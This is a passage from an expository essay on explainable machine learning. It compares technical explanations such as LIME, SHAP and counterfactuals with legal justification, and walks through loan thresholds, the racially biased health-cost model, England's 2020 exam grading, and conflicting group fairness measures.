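LIME would draw a new line for that applicant, close to her own scores. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because different people then get different explanations of the same rule. They compare it to a person who turns a man down, saying they never date men under six feet, and a month later is seriously dating someone who is 5 feet 8. The stated reason fit the first man, but it can't have been the real one. Babic and Cohen call these explanations "insincere-by-design", but make clear that they don't attribute intentions to software.

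The comparison is too harsh on explanations that are accurate for one person. Ana's shortest routes to a loan are low debt or long residence, and Ben's is a steady income. Their explanations differ because the same formula treats people with different records differently, but both are exactly true of it. The objection is much stronger against a surrogate that fits badly or a short list of factors that a lender presents as complete.

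The point about blame is also sound, though it has less to do with LIME than Babic and Cohen suggest. Blaming someone usually requires knowing their motives, and a model has none. If a manager kept the residence feature knowing that it excluded recent immigrants, the evidence would be in the lender's emails and meeting notes, not in any calculation on the formula. For the same reason, the remedy they prefer, a model simple enough to read directly, would solve only part of the problem, since even the full loan table contains no reason why debt should count.

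### The case for justification

If even a perfectly readable model doesn't show whether a decision is justified, the law could require the justification directly. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues for this approach in credit scoring and calls it "justifiable AI". The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case they can make for it. Intuition or bias may sway a judge, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and legal sources. Nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity, and Górski thinks that technical explanations often give refused applicants something comparable to such a record.

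A justification, in Górski's sense, sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connects them in an argument that both the applicant and a supervisory body can follow. A Polish court may rely on an expert witness, and in practice rarely departs from the expert's opinion, but it can't justify its judgment merely by reporting that an expert has decided the matter. A bank that buys scores from a credit bureau should likewise have to explain why the score supports a refusal. Górski reads this duty into the European Union's existing consumer credit law, and calls compliance by technical explanation alone a "regulatory fiction".

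The evidence for that charge comes from studies, some of them Górski's own, in which lawyers struggled with the output of explanation programs. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but the programs gave them text with the influential words highlighted. The studies are good evidence that raw output baffles people outside machine learning, but they don't show that a written justification would serve applicants better. Górski also tends to treat justification and useful advice as the same thing, though an explanation can provide one without the other. Telling Ana to reduce her debts gives her something to do, but it doesn't justify the refusal. Even a flawless justification might leave her with nothing she could do.

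Babic and colleagues argue that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than a right to an explanation, and that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. Doctors don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, yet people trust it because of the testing and the institutions behind it. Understanding can also reduce trust. If a simple, transparent formula for allocating donated organs were fair except that it gave lower priority to anyone who drove a red sports car, patients would trust it less after reading it.

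Babic and colleagues take the American appeal court as their legal model. An appellate judge takes the trial judge's opinion as written and asks whether its reasons are sound, even if the trial judge is a former prosecutor suspected of favouring the police. Similarly, a patient placed low in a queue for a kidney would receive an argument about need, the chance of a successful transplant and expected survival, along with limits such as a ban on considering race. The justification may appeal to a fair procedure, the distribution of results, or both. Babic and colleagues would not require one for every prediction. High-frequency trading needs none, decisions about scarce medical care probably always need one, and for much in between a person might apply for one, as people apply for an appeal.

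But judging a justification often requires knowing the causes. A ban on using race means little unless someone can find out whether the model uses it. The same problem arises in another of their own examples, where a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it is four times as likely to refuse Black patients as white ones. The policy may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it is hard to justify if the hospital's measure misses illness in Black patients. Finding out which is true requires examining how the measure works.

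Courts do sometimes consider the real grounds of a decision. Babic and colleagues accept that a bribe to the trial judge would matter on appeal. American administrative law has a broader exception, which Babic and Cohen mention in a footnote. Under a 1943 Supreme Court ruling, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The rule guards against respectable arguments that lawyers devise afterwards. Without a similar rule, a lender could refuse people for one reason and justify the refusals with another.

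Language models make this danger more pressing, since they can produce a lawful-sounding argument for almost any refusal. Górski suggests that they could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation programs, with expert-written rules to limit their errors. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate the task, because facts about past decisions can't determine which moral principle should prevail. They still think that requiring a justification has value, even when decision-makers may give false ones. When an institution has to state its grounds, other people can examine and challenge them.

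### The human standard

The demand for justification rests in large part on a comparison with judges and officials. The same comparison can also be used to defend technical explanations, since people's accounts of their own decisions are partial too. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that explaining a computer's decision doesn't require tracing the flow of bits, just as explaining a person's decision doesn't require tracing signals through neurons. In their view, a legal explanation usually has to show how certain factors affected the outcome in a particular case. If someone suspects that race played an improper part in a loan decision, an investigator can change only the recorded race and run the application again. A different result would show that race affected the decision, and the lender wouldn't have to reveal the model's internal workings.

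Such answers are reliable only if the explanation also holds for cases close to the one being explained. If a lender tells Ana that her debt was decisive, she can expect that paying it off would have changed the result. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call this counterfactual faithfulness and note that a regulator could measure how often an explanation system achieves it. A law could then require explanations for a certain proportion of decisions, or in certain contexts.

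People and software have different weaknesses as sources of explanation. A doctor who recorded no reasons for a diagnosis can still try to give some when a patient sues, though memory and self-interest may distort them. Software isn't subject to social pressure and can repeat a decision exactly, but only if its designers had it store the inputs. Its explanations are also limited to factors that were recorded. If a dataset has never included age, an investigator will struggle to find out which features stand in for age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that designers need to plan for explanation before any dispute arises.

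If a model is held to "the same standard as people", the standard depends on whom it replaces, because American law holds different people to different standards. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge errors. No one can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. An agency must give public reasons for a new policy, but when a court reviews one of its individual decisions, the agency usually has to show only that the decision wasn't arbitrary. Under this principle, an institution that had to explain its decisions before it adopted a model must still explain them afterward.

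In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends simplified explanations on philosophical grounds. Suppose a city council bans tall buildings. It would explain the decision better by stating the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority than by scanning its members' brains before the vote. Such statements compress and idealise what went on in the members' heads, and people accept them as a basis for judging the decision. Like a brain, a large neural network is too complex for anyone to follow step by step. Zerilli therefore argues that when a model takes over an official's job, the kind of explanation that suffices for the official should, other things being equal, suffice for the model.

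The explanation must be brief enough to understand, ideally in the everyday language of beliefs and goals, and it must let someone predict, much better than chance, what the system would do with other inputs. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that told wolves from huskies, and the explanation showed that the model relied on snow in the background. "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is a crude description of a neural network, but it tells a reader enough to reject the model's grounds, because snow is not a property of wolves.

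Such an explanation lets someone who already knows the relevant standards, such as those of prudent lending, assess the decision, though Zerilli doesn't claim that it justifies anything by itself. Sometimes knowing the standards isn't enough. If a lender's data showed that people who apply on Tuesdays repay more often, a complete account of the model might end with that correlation, and a credit officer couldn't tell whether the pattern was real or accidental. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss every such finding merely because it conflicts with intuition.

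The argument is weakest where it claims that there is no basis for thinking explanations of models less faithful than the reasons people give. No one has a good measure of how faithful human reasons are, so there is little evidence for the comparison. In some tests of SHAP, a second run often changed the top feature, which also shows that an explanation program doesn't automatically meet the condition of prediction. The condition is still worth keeping because it closes a gap in the case for justification. If the grounds a lender states must also predict its decisions, it can't easily invent them afterwards. The lender could tell Ana that it refused her because of her debts, since an otherwise identical applicant with low debt gets the loan, but it couldn't cite the lack of a steady income.

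### A moral right to an explanation

These arguments concern what an explanation should contain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), asks why anyone is owed one. The argument starts from an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, and its main steps are these:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to advance those interests within an institution.
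2. To do this they need to know how the institution decides. Looking ahead, they need to know how to act to get the result they want. Looking back, they need to be able to recognise a mistake or an unfair rule and hold someone responsible for it.
3. In large hierarchical institutions that people can't easily avoid, they won't reliably have this knowledge unless the institution must explain itself.
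4. The burden on institutions is not so great that it outweighs the interest.

The conclusion is that people have a right to explanations of how the institution's rules led to the decision and why those rules are justified. Ana would need the causal explanation to decide whether to pay off her debts or wait until she has lived longer at her address. She would need the normative explanation to argue that the lender shouldn't consider how long she has lived there at all. On this view, a person needs both explanation and justification to speak up for herself, so there is no need to choose between them.

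Critics doubt that the moral case for explanation supports a right to it. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor draws on philosophical work about explanation to argue that the moral motives behind the right call for something difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. In *No Right to an Explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation.

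The third step looks the weakest, because other safeguards might protect people as well or better. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe two such safeguards. Statistical evidence can show that a loan system approves more men than women when other factors are equal, a pattern that no single refusal would reveal. In rarer cases, a mathematical proof can guarantee that a system follows an agreed procedure, as with some voting schemes. But they also say that statistics can't establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. A lender might pass an audit for overall fairness even though Ana's file contains somebody else's debts. She is the person most likely to spot that error, but she can do so only if someone tells her that debt affected the decision. This supports a right to learn the facts used and the main factors more than it supports a right to a full account of the model, which she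 might be unable to use.

The fourth step depends on the setting. Hospitals expect newly qualified doctors to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but they don't ask the same of experienced doctors, who make fewer mistakes and whose time is more valuable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues use this example to show that requiring explanations has drawbacks. Requiring them everywhere, they add, could burden small companies and push developers towards models that are easier to explain but worse. There should be no requirement to explain how a toaster determines that bread is ready. For loans, however, they think society may reasonably accept the burden, and a slightly less accurate model, to verify that the system doesn't discriminate.

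### How legal experts judged the explanations

Much of this debate concerns what explanations could do for someone who knows the law. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) put this question to experts on European data protection law and automated decisions. The researchers approached about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The group was small by design, and the researchers don't claim that its views are representative.

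In the questionnaire, the experts played the role of a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a customer was a high credit risk. The model was trained on a corrected version of the German Credit data and was right in about 82 percent of test cases. Each expert considered two customers whom the model had rated as high risk, one correctly and one wrongly. The bank had refused both.

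All nine experts saw a SHAP chart of the features that mattered most across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal. The three were a SHAP chart for that customer, a list of several different counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from LORE. One rule led to the refusal, and the other would have led to approval. Every explanation came with a short text.

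The general chart did worst. The experts thought it gave too little information about the customer's own case, and one suspected it was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. The experts were evenly split on whether the individual SHAP chart would help a customer contest the refusal. Some found LORE's rules clear, while others found them hardly helpful. DiCE did somewhat better, and a small majority thought its counterfactuals were suitable for contesting a decision.

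DiCE could show a customer what to change, but most of the experts considered it inadequate for checking whether the bank's decision was lawful and fair. They held this view more strongly about the individual SHAP chart. One expert called the DiCE explanation "great to make a customer happy" but found it no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. The experts gave similar answers whether or not the model had rated the customer correctly. State and colleagues could not say that any one method complied with data protection law.

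Some of these complaints concern presentation. The experts wanted plain language, text alongside the charts, and layers of detail that a customer could open as needed. A bank could supply all of this without changing the method. The objection about lawfulness concerns what the explanations contain. In two of the six interviews, experts argued prominently for adding a justification to the technical explanation. One remarked that such explanations mostly lack the arguments a person would want to make against a refusal. These experts agree with Górski about what is missing, though they wanted a justification to supplement the technical account, not replace it. The study did not give the experts a written justification to compare, so it can't show whether one would have helped them judge the refusals.

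## Whether explanations reveal the value judgements in a model

The lender's design choices, such as predicting repayment and setting the threshold at 0.65, are value judgements, because the lender could reasonably have chosen differently and each choice affects things people care about. Anyone who objects to the lender's policy, and not just to a mistake in applying it, needs to know what the choices were and who made them.

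### The argument that models expose trade-offs

The demand for explainable models may bring such choices into the open, at least in government. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges*, make the case for this. Their argument has four main steps:

1. A machine-learning system optimises some quantity, and its users have to specify that quantity.
2. Many public policies serve aims that conflict, and nobody has said how much each aim counts.
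3. Policy-makers who hand such a policy to a model must therefore be more explicit about their aims than they were before.
4. When they have to explain the model, they expose those aims and the trade-offs between them.

Coyle and Weller conclude that the public may have to debate the weights that models give to different aims. They add that technical explanations will often work only if the organisation using the model is trustworthy and accountable.

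A developer has to give a fitting procedure a number to optimise, but can do so without thinking about it. Standard software usually counts every error equally. A developer who leaves that setting alone has decided, perhaps without noticing, that turning away a good borrower is as bad as lending to one who defaults. Manley (2020) remarks in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* that developers often dismiss the question of what to optimise in this way.

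Coyle's Brookings essay *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* gives examples of unstated compromises. During the pandemic, a government might have wanted its emergency loans to go to the businesses with the most employees, or to those most likely to repay. Ministers who disagreed about this could still agree on the criteria for a loan, but a model would need an objective, such as saving jobs, maximising repayments or giving the two equal weight. Coyle thinks the problem is rare where everyone wants the same thing, as when a bank and its customers both want to stop fraud. Even then, somebody has to decide how many legitimate payments the bank may block for each fraudulent one it stops.

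The argument is weaker on who specifies the aim. Suppose a contractor builds the emergency loan model and trains it on repayment, because the agency has records of repayments but none of jobs saved. Repayment becomes the scheme's aim, although no minister chose it. Using a model meant that someone had to choose an aim, but it didn't ensure that this person had the authority to do so or told anyone about the choice.

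Whether explaining the model then exposes the trade-off depends on what counts as an explanation. If the agency has to state what the model optimises and why, the public will learn from that statement that the agency put repayment ahead of jobs. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search start from the finished model and require no information about what its developers were trying to achieve. Coyle concedes in her Brookings essay that more explainability will never resolve the problem of unstated aims.

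Coyle and Weller are still right that a trained model always has an objective, which a court or legislature can ask to see. A committee of officials may have no agreed objective to disclose.

### The judgement behind Ana's refusal

The lender's threshold shows how much an explanation of a score can leave out. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 7 and a default costs it 13, in hundreds of euros. If p is the probability of repayment, the lender can expect a loan to return

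7p − 13(1 − p)

The lender neither gains nor loses money by refusing a loan, so lending is worthwhile when p is at least 13/(13 + 7), or 0.65. Ana's probability is 0.60, so the expected return on her loan is 4.2 − 5.2 = −1.0, a loss of 100 euros. The lender therefore refuses her.

This calculation includes only the lender's money. A person who would have repaid but gets no loan may have to borrow at a much higher rate, or go without the car that would have got them to work. Suppose the lender, or a legislature, decides to count that harm and puts it at 5. It arises only when the applicant would have repaid, so refusing someone now has an expected cost of 5p. Lending is the better choice when

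7p − 13(1 − p) ≥ −5p

which means that p must be at least 13/25, or 0.52. Refusing Ana would cost 3.0 and lending to her would cost 1.0, so she gets the loan.

| Harm of refusing a good borrower | Threshold | Ana (0.60) | Ben (0.50) | Ana's attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13/20 = 0.65 | refuse | refuse | debt −0.20, residence −0.10 |
| 5 | 13/25 = 0.52 | grant | refuse | debt −0.20, residence −0.10 |
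| 6 | 13/26 = 0.50 | grant | grant | debt −0.20, residence −0.10 |

The attributions in the last column compare Ana with an applicant who has all three advantages. They are the same in every row because the scoring formula has not changed. Any harm above about 1.7 would have got Ana her loan, so the decision to count the harm at all mattered more to her than its exact size. Neither SHAP nor LIME, applied to her score, would show her that someone had made that decision. Under the lower threshold, the lender would also accept applicants with low debt and long residence but no steady income, because they score 0.60 too. The higher threshold excluded everyone without a steady income.

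Counterfactual explanations change with the threshold. At 0.65, Ben needs a steady income to get a loan, but at 0.52 low debt alone would be enough. Someone who collected explanations from many applicants could work out roughly where the threshold lies, but not the reasoning behind it. Another lender might lose 26 on a default, earn 9 on a repaid loan and count the harm of a wrongful refusal at 5. Its threshold would be 26/40, also 0.65. This lender takes the harm to refused borrowers into account and the first ignores it, yet both make the same decisions and give applicants the same explanations.

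Developers can also build the weights into the training. Manley describes a policing tool developed by the University of Cambridge and Durham Constabulary, an English police force. Its developers gave more weight to "dangerous errors", such as releasing someone who goes on to reoffend violently, than to "cautious errors", such as detaining someone who would not have reoffended. As a result, the model makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. Different weights would have produced a different model and probably different attributions. But a detained person who received a list of influential features could not tell from it that the developers preferred cautious errors, one of which may have led to the detention. Manley recommends that organisations state and justify both the objective and the weights, even when they weight all errors equally.

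### What different kinds of transparency can reach

The philosopher Rune Nyrup has examined why explanation programs miss value judgements and whether other kinds of disclosure do better. In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (2022), Nyrup counts a choice as value-laden even if nobody thought about values when making it, so an unquestioned default setting can qualify.

Nyrup distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Epistemic transparency discloses the evidence and uncertainty behind a conclusion. Its supporters hope that experts can then leave the value judgements to whoever relies on their work. For example, the lender's data scientists would report a probability of 0.60 and let the board choose the threshold. Retrospective value transparency discloses the values that motivated or influenced a choice. Prospective value transparency discloses the effects that relying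 on the model is likely to have, and the values that would justify accepting them. A lender that said it records residence in order to reduce defaults would be transparent retrospectively. For prospective transparency, it would also have to say that people who have recently moved to the country will get fewer loans.

Most explanation programs aim at epistemic transparency. They are meant to help people judge whether a model relies on acceptable grounds, but Nyrup finds that they only partly succeed. They test only a few of the possible changes to a case, and many readers can't follow the results. Readers also need to know how the features relate to the world, but developers often use machine learning because it finds patterns that nobody yet understands.

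Nyrup discusses three of the ways value judgements enter a model. One is problem formulation, which the researchers Samir Passi and Solon Barocas describe as "turning amorphous goals into well-specified problems". An employer that wants software to find good job applicants must decide what "good" means. Sales figures are easy to collect but don't measure teamwork. Managers could rate the teamwork of past employees, but their ratings would be unreliable and might be biased. Nyrup thinks retrospective transparency works well here, because asking the designers why they chose sales figures and what they rejected will show fairly directly what they valued.

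Value judgements also come from inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from the evidence. Different errors harm different people, so any choice that makes one error more likely than another involves a value judgement. The lender's choice of threshold is an example, and the board could disclose the costs it had in mind. But designers can't disclose effects they haven't noticed, and they can easily miss errors caused by biased data.

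### A health-care model that predicted cost

Nyrup's example of such an error comes from American health care. Hospitals used a commercial model to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra care, such as more attention from nurses. Its developers used health care spending as the target variable, perhaps because spending data were plentiful. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients tended to have less spent on them than other equally ill patients.

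Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019) that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The hospital they studied automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent. At that cutoff, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

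They also trained new models on the same patients with different target variables. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing what the model predicted therefore almost doubled their share, with no change to the data about each patient.

An attribution for a patient who missed the cutoff would have listed features such as low past spending. The list would have been faithful to the model, but a doctor might have read it as evidence that the patient was fairly healthy. It would not have included race, which was not one of the model's features. Disclosing the target variable would have been more useful, because anyone who knew about unequal access to care could then have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need. But the disclosure wouldn't have shown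 how large the problem was. A test against the model's own target would have revealed little wrong, because predicted and actual spending matched about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the disparity by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health.

This is why Nyrup thinks that managing inductive risk also requires prospective transparency. Someone has to examine how the model affects people, using data it wasn't trained on. Finding the error doesn't remove the need for a value judgement. Records of illness might be sparser than records of spending, so a model that predicted illness could make more errors overall but distribute them more fairly.

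### Solutions that nobody intended

Nyrup's remaining source of value judgements is specification gaming, in which a system meets the formal objective in a way its designers didn't want. One program that played a computer game learned to crash the game just before losing. A skin lesion classifier learned that malignant lesions were more likely to have a ruler beside them in the photograph.

The lender could have a similar problem. Suppose its old records marked a loan as repaid whenever the borrower replaced it with a bigger one. A model could then score well by favouring people who keep rolling over their debts. If Ana asked the designers about their values, they could honestly say they wanted borrowers who repay. Prospective transparency might also fail, because a tester has to suspect a problem before looking for it.

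Explanation programs can help here. LIME showed that a classifier of newsgroup posts depended on the word "Posting", and a similar method could highlight the ruler in a photograph. Nyrup regards the kinds of transparency as complementary, and specification gaming is a good reason to agree, since a technical explanation may reveal what a sincere statement of values leaves out. Technical explanations work best when the feature a model relies on is absurd. If the model has settled on one reasonable interpretation of a vague goal, each item in the explanation may look sensible.

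### Recording choices and testing results

Legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed ways of disclosing what a technical explanation omits. Selbst and Barocas, in their 2018 article on explainable machines, want designers to document the values and constraints that shaped their understanding of the problem, how these affected the model, and how the institution uses the model's output in final decisions. In the lender's case, such a record might show that the board discussed the harm to refused applicants and decided not to count it. Ana would then know which decision to challenge. Such records mainly disclose choices after they were made, so they depend on what the designers noticed and how honestly they wrote it down.

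In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that people can always understand a technology through its design and goals, and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes, however complicated its internal workings are. An institution should therefore state what a system is for and test whether it achieves that. With the health-care model, for example, a hospital could have stated that the goal was to help the sickest patients, then checked whether the model did so.

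Testing is harder for the lender. It sees whether the people it accepts repay, but it never finds out whether Ana would have. It could learn more by lending to a random sample of applicants just below the threshold, but this would cost money. Without such an experiment, the lender can measure its losses from defaults much better than the harm it does by refusing good borrowers, which makes that harm easy to leave out of the objective.

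A law that requires disclosure must also get developers to do it well. Tjaden (2025), in *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, reports an experiment in which 124 participants had to provide explanations under six versions of a policy. The policy's length affected how far they engaged with some of its requirements, but its stated purpose had no measurable effect, and the explanations were poor overall. Because the experiment tested explanations of models, it is only indirect evidence about records of design choices. Still, it suggests that a legislature shouldn't rely on a general statement that disclosure is meant to reveal trade-offs. A rule would be easier to follow and enforce if it named the items developers must disclose, such as the target variable, the weight of each kind of error, the threshold and the main alternatives the designers rejected.

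### The 2020 exam grades in England

England's replacement for its 2020 school exams is a useful test of these ideas because the government had published its aims and the method was fairly simple. In March 2020 the government cancelled the summer exams, including A levels, on which most university offers depend. Williamson (2020), in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to have grades calculated from teachers' judgements and other evidence. Ofqual was to standardise them between schools and, as far as possible, keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years.

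Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades for each subject at each school from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for differences in the pupils' previous exam results. In large classes, pupils received the predicted grades in rank order, and the grades their teachers had submitted were not used.

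For example, if about a tenth of a school's physics pupils usually get an A, the model allows three As in a new class of thirty with similar earlier results. If the teacher thinks five pupils deserve an A, those ranked fourth and fifth still get a B, however good their work.

Ofqual had reasons to distrust the teachers' grades. Research suggested that teachers predict grades that are too high about twice as often as grades that are too low, and some teachers are more generous than others, so pupils with strict teachers would have lost out. The teachers' proposed grades would also have raised the share of A-level entries given the top grade, A*, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent.

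On results day, 39.1 percent of 718,276 A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, 58.7 percent were the same and 2.2 percent were higher. The share at A or above was 27.6 percent, compared with 37.7 percent in the teachers' proposals. Many pupils lost university places that depended on their grades. After a few days of protest, the government abandoned the calculated grades and gave pupils the ones their teachers had proposed.

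Coyle's Brookings essay presents this as a failure to define goals and says the government had not publicly stated its aim of preventing grade inflation, but official documents show that it had. The government told Parliament on 23 March that grades would follow a similar pattern to other years, as Ofqual notes, and published the minister's letter on 3 April in *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual*. On 22 May, after a consultation in which 89 percent of respondents supported the model's aims, Ofqual (2020) announced that it would generally give more weight to a school's past results than to its teachers' grades.

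The public didn't have an exact account of how Ofqual would balance its aims against each other. Ofqual listed five: giving pupils their most likely grades, treating as many as possible in the same way, protecting them from systematic disadvantage, using a method that exam boards could deliver, and making that method easy to explain where possible. It expected these aims to conflict and promised to seek "an optimal balance". People could support all five without learning who would lose when two of them conflicted.

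Ofqual faced one conflict with the same structure as the lender's choice of threshold. It recognised that giving many pupils too low a grade would have far more serious consequences than giving them too high a grade, since the results were meant to let them move on to work or study. This was a reason to grade generously, just as counting the harm of a wrongful refusal is a reason to lower the threshold. The reasons against generosity were the minister's direction, the credibility of the grades, and fairness to pupils from other years who would compete for the same places. Ofqual decided to keep overall results broadly in line with earlier years and to be lenient on points of detail.

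Ofqual made another value judgement, in the form of a technical setting, when it chose how to treat small classes. No statistical model can reliably predict the grades of four pupils, so the smallest groups kept their teachers' grades, and somewhat larger ones got a mixture of teachers' grades and the model's. Ofqual had to decide where each category ended, and simulated three options with the 2019 results, assuming that teachers graded generously.

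| Teachers' grades alone up to | Mixture up to | Simulated rise in A-level grades at A or above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pupil | 10 pupils | 0.43 percentage points |
| 5 pupils | 15 pupils | 0.89 percentage points |
| 10 pupils | 20 pupils | 1.51 percentage points |

It chose 5 and 15 as a compromise between statistical reliability, grade inflation and consistent treatment. The choice affected some pupils far more than others. Of the schools and colleges entering pupils for Latin, 72.4 percent had groups in the smallest category, compared with 9.1 percent for mathematics. The share of Latin pupils who received an A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, while in mathematics the difference was 0.4 points.

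Small classes are also more common in private schools. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged in a statement to Parliament's Education Committee in September 2020 that the exemption had benefited these schools. He said Ofqual had known about this but found no solution, and that standardisation still left private schools with less of an advantage than unadjusted grades would have. Ofqual's analysis found no widening of the gap between richer and poorer pupils. Coyle emphasises the thousands of grades the model lowered in poorer areas. Both accounts can be true, because the average gap may stay the same while individual pupils at low-scoring schools suffer badly.

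According to Taylor, the method failed to win public confidence even though it worked exactly as Ofqual had intended. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, accepts that teachers' grades could reasonably be adjusted according to how such grades have compared with exam results at the same school. It considers the design unfair because it made individual grades follow the school's past results in such detail, when a grade is supposed to reflect individual achievement. Taylor doubts that a better algorithm would have made much difference, since pupils would still have received lower grades than they expected without a chance to sit the exam.

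An explanation of a single result would have revealed the value judgement clearly. The pupil ranked fourth would have got an A if the teacher had ranked her third, or if earlier pupils at her school had done better. A parent who heard this in May would have understood the policy better than one who had read all five aims. But the regulators published technical details only on results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, which reviewed similar failures in all four countries of the United Kingdom, attributes the delay to short timescales, a wish to avoid worrying pupils, and concern that teachers might change the grades they submitted. Where the regulators tested public acceptance, they mostly asked about the process of calculating grades rather than its impact on individuals.

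According to a letter from the UK Parliament's Education Committee, Ofqual's board minutes show serious doubts about whether the system could be fair to individual pupils, but the regulator proceeded as the minister had directed. Publishing those doubts along with a few worked examples would have been prospective transparency in Nyrup's sense. The policy might still have failed, but the public could have objected before the grades affected anyone's university place.

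### When vague aims are useful

Coyle and Weller expect explainable models to force politicians to state their aims, but Coyle's essay warns that this can do harm. Coyle writes that compromises "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". People who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. If a developer asks them how much weight to give each purpose, they may no longer be able to agree.

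Bail decisions raise a similar difficulty. Coyle cites a model suggesting that an algorithm could cut the American prison population by 40 percent without increasing reoffending, but the same algorithm might deny bail to a higher proportion of people from minority groups. Some scholars welcome the chance to make this trade-off explicit. They argue that a legislature could require that equal proportions of each group get bail, and the algorithm would still do better than judges. This requirement would mean choosing one definition of fairness over others that may conflict with it. Coyle replies that the disagreement is political, that writing an objective into software won't settle it where people distrust the police and the courts, and that governments should first make those institutions trustworthy.

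The warning has some force because models and officials handle a vague aim differently. Under sentencing guidelines, judges who favour rehabilitation and judges who favour retribution each decide some of the cases, so neither view loses in all of them. A model applies the same weights to every case. People who would have opposed those weights lose whenever the weights affect the outcome, and they may not find out why if nobody publishes the weights.

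Coyle's concern is therefore a better argument against automating a contested decision than against disclosing the objective of a model already in use. Once an agency uses a model, somebody has chosen the weights, so keeping the objective secret no longer preserves the compromise. An agency that wants to keep the compromise could automate only what the parties have agreed on. For the emergency loans, software could check whether each business meets the published criteria without ministers having to decide whether the scheme was meant to save jobs or to get the money back.

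## Trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability

An institution that states its objective openly may still find that no model meets all its goals. Computer scientists have paid most attention to the conflicts between accuracy and fairness to different groups, and between accuracy and interpretability. Part of the fairness conflict follows from arithmetic, so no developer can avoid it. Much of the rest depends on which models a developer has tried, what "accuracy" measures, and how people use the scores.

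### Measures of fairness between groups

Suppose 400 newcomers to the country and 400 settled residents apply to the lender for a loan. All the settled residents have lived at their address for a long time, and none of the newcomers has. The groups are otherwise alike. In each, a quarter of applicants have both a steady income and low debt, a quarter have only the steady income, a quarter have only the low debt, and a quarter have neither. Suppose also that the model's scores match actual repayment rates, so that 60 of every 100 applicants who score 0.60 would repay. A threshold of 0.65 then gives these results.

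| | Newcomers | Settled residents |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Would repay | 230 | 270 |
| Get a loan | 100 | 200 |
| Get a loan and repay it | 80 | 160 |
| Would repay but get no loan | 150 | 110 |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines several measures that people use to judge such results. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, regardless of group. The lender's scores are calibrated because, in both groups, 60 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.60 repay.

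The predictive value of a prediction is the share of people who receive it for whom it comes true. Approval has a predictive value of 80 percent for both newcomers (80 of 100) and settled residents (160 of 200). Chouldechova calls this equality predictive parity.

Error-rate balance requires the model to make each kind of error equally often in both groups, among people who would behave in the same way. The lender fails this test because it turns away 65 percent of the newcomers who would repay (150 of 230), but only 41 percent of the settled residents who would (110 of 270). It also fails statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates, because it lends to 25 percent of newcomers and 50 percent of settled residents.

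The lender could defend itself by citing calibration and predictive value, a newcomer could cite the error rates against it, and both sets of figures would be correct.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova proved that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable when an imperfect tool predicts something that is more common in one group than in another. The proof concerns tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and uses four quantities for each group:

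- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk label.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk label.

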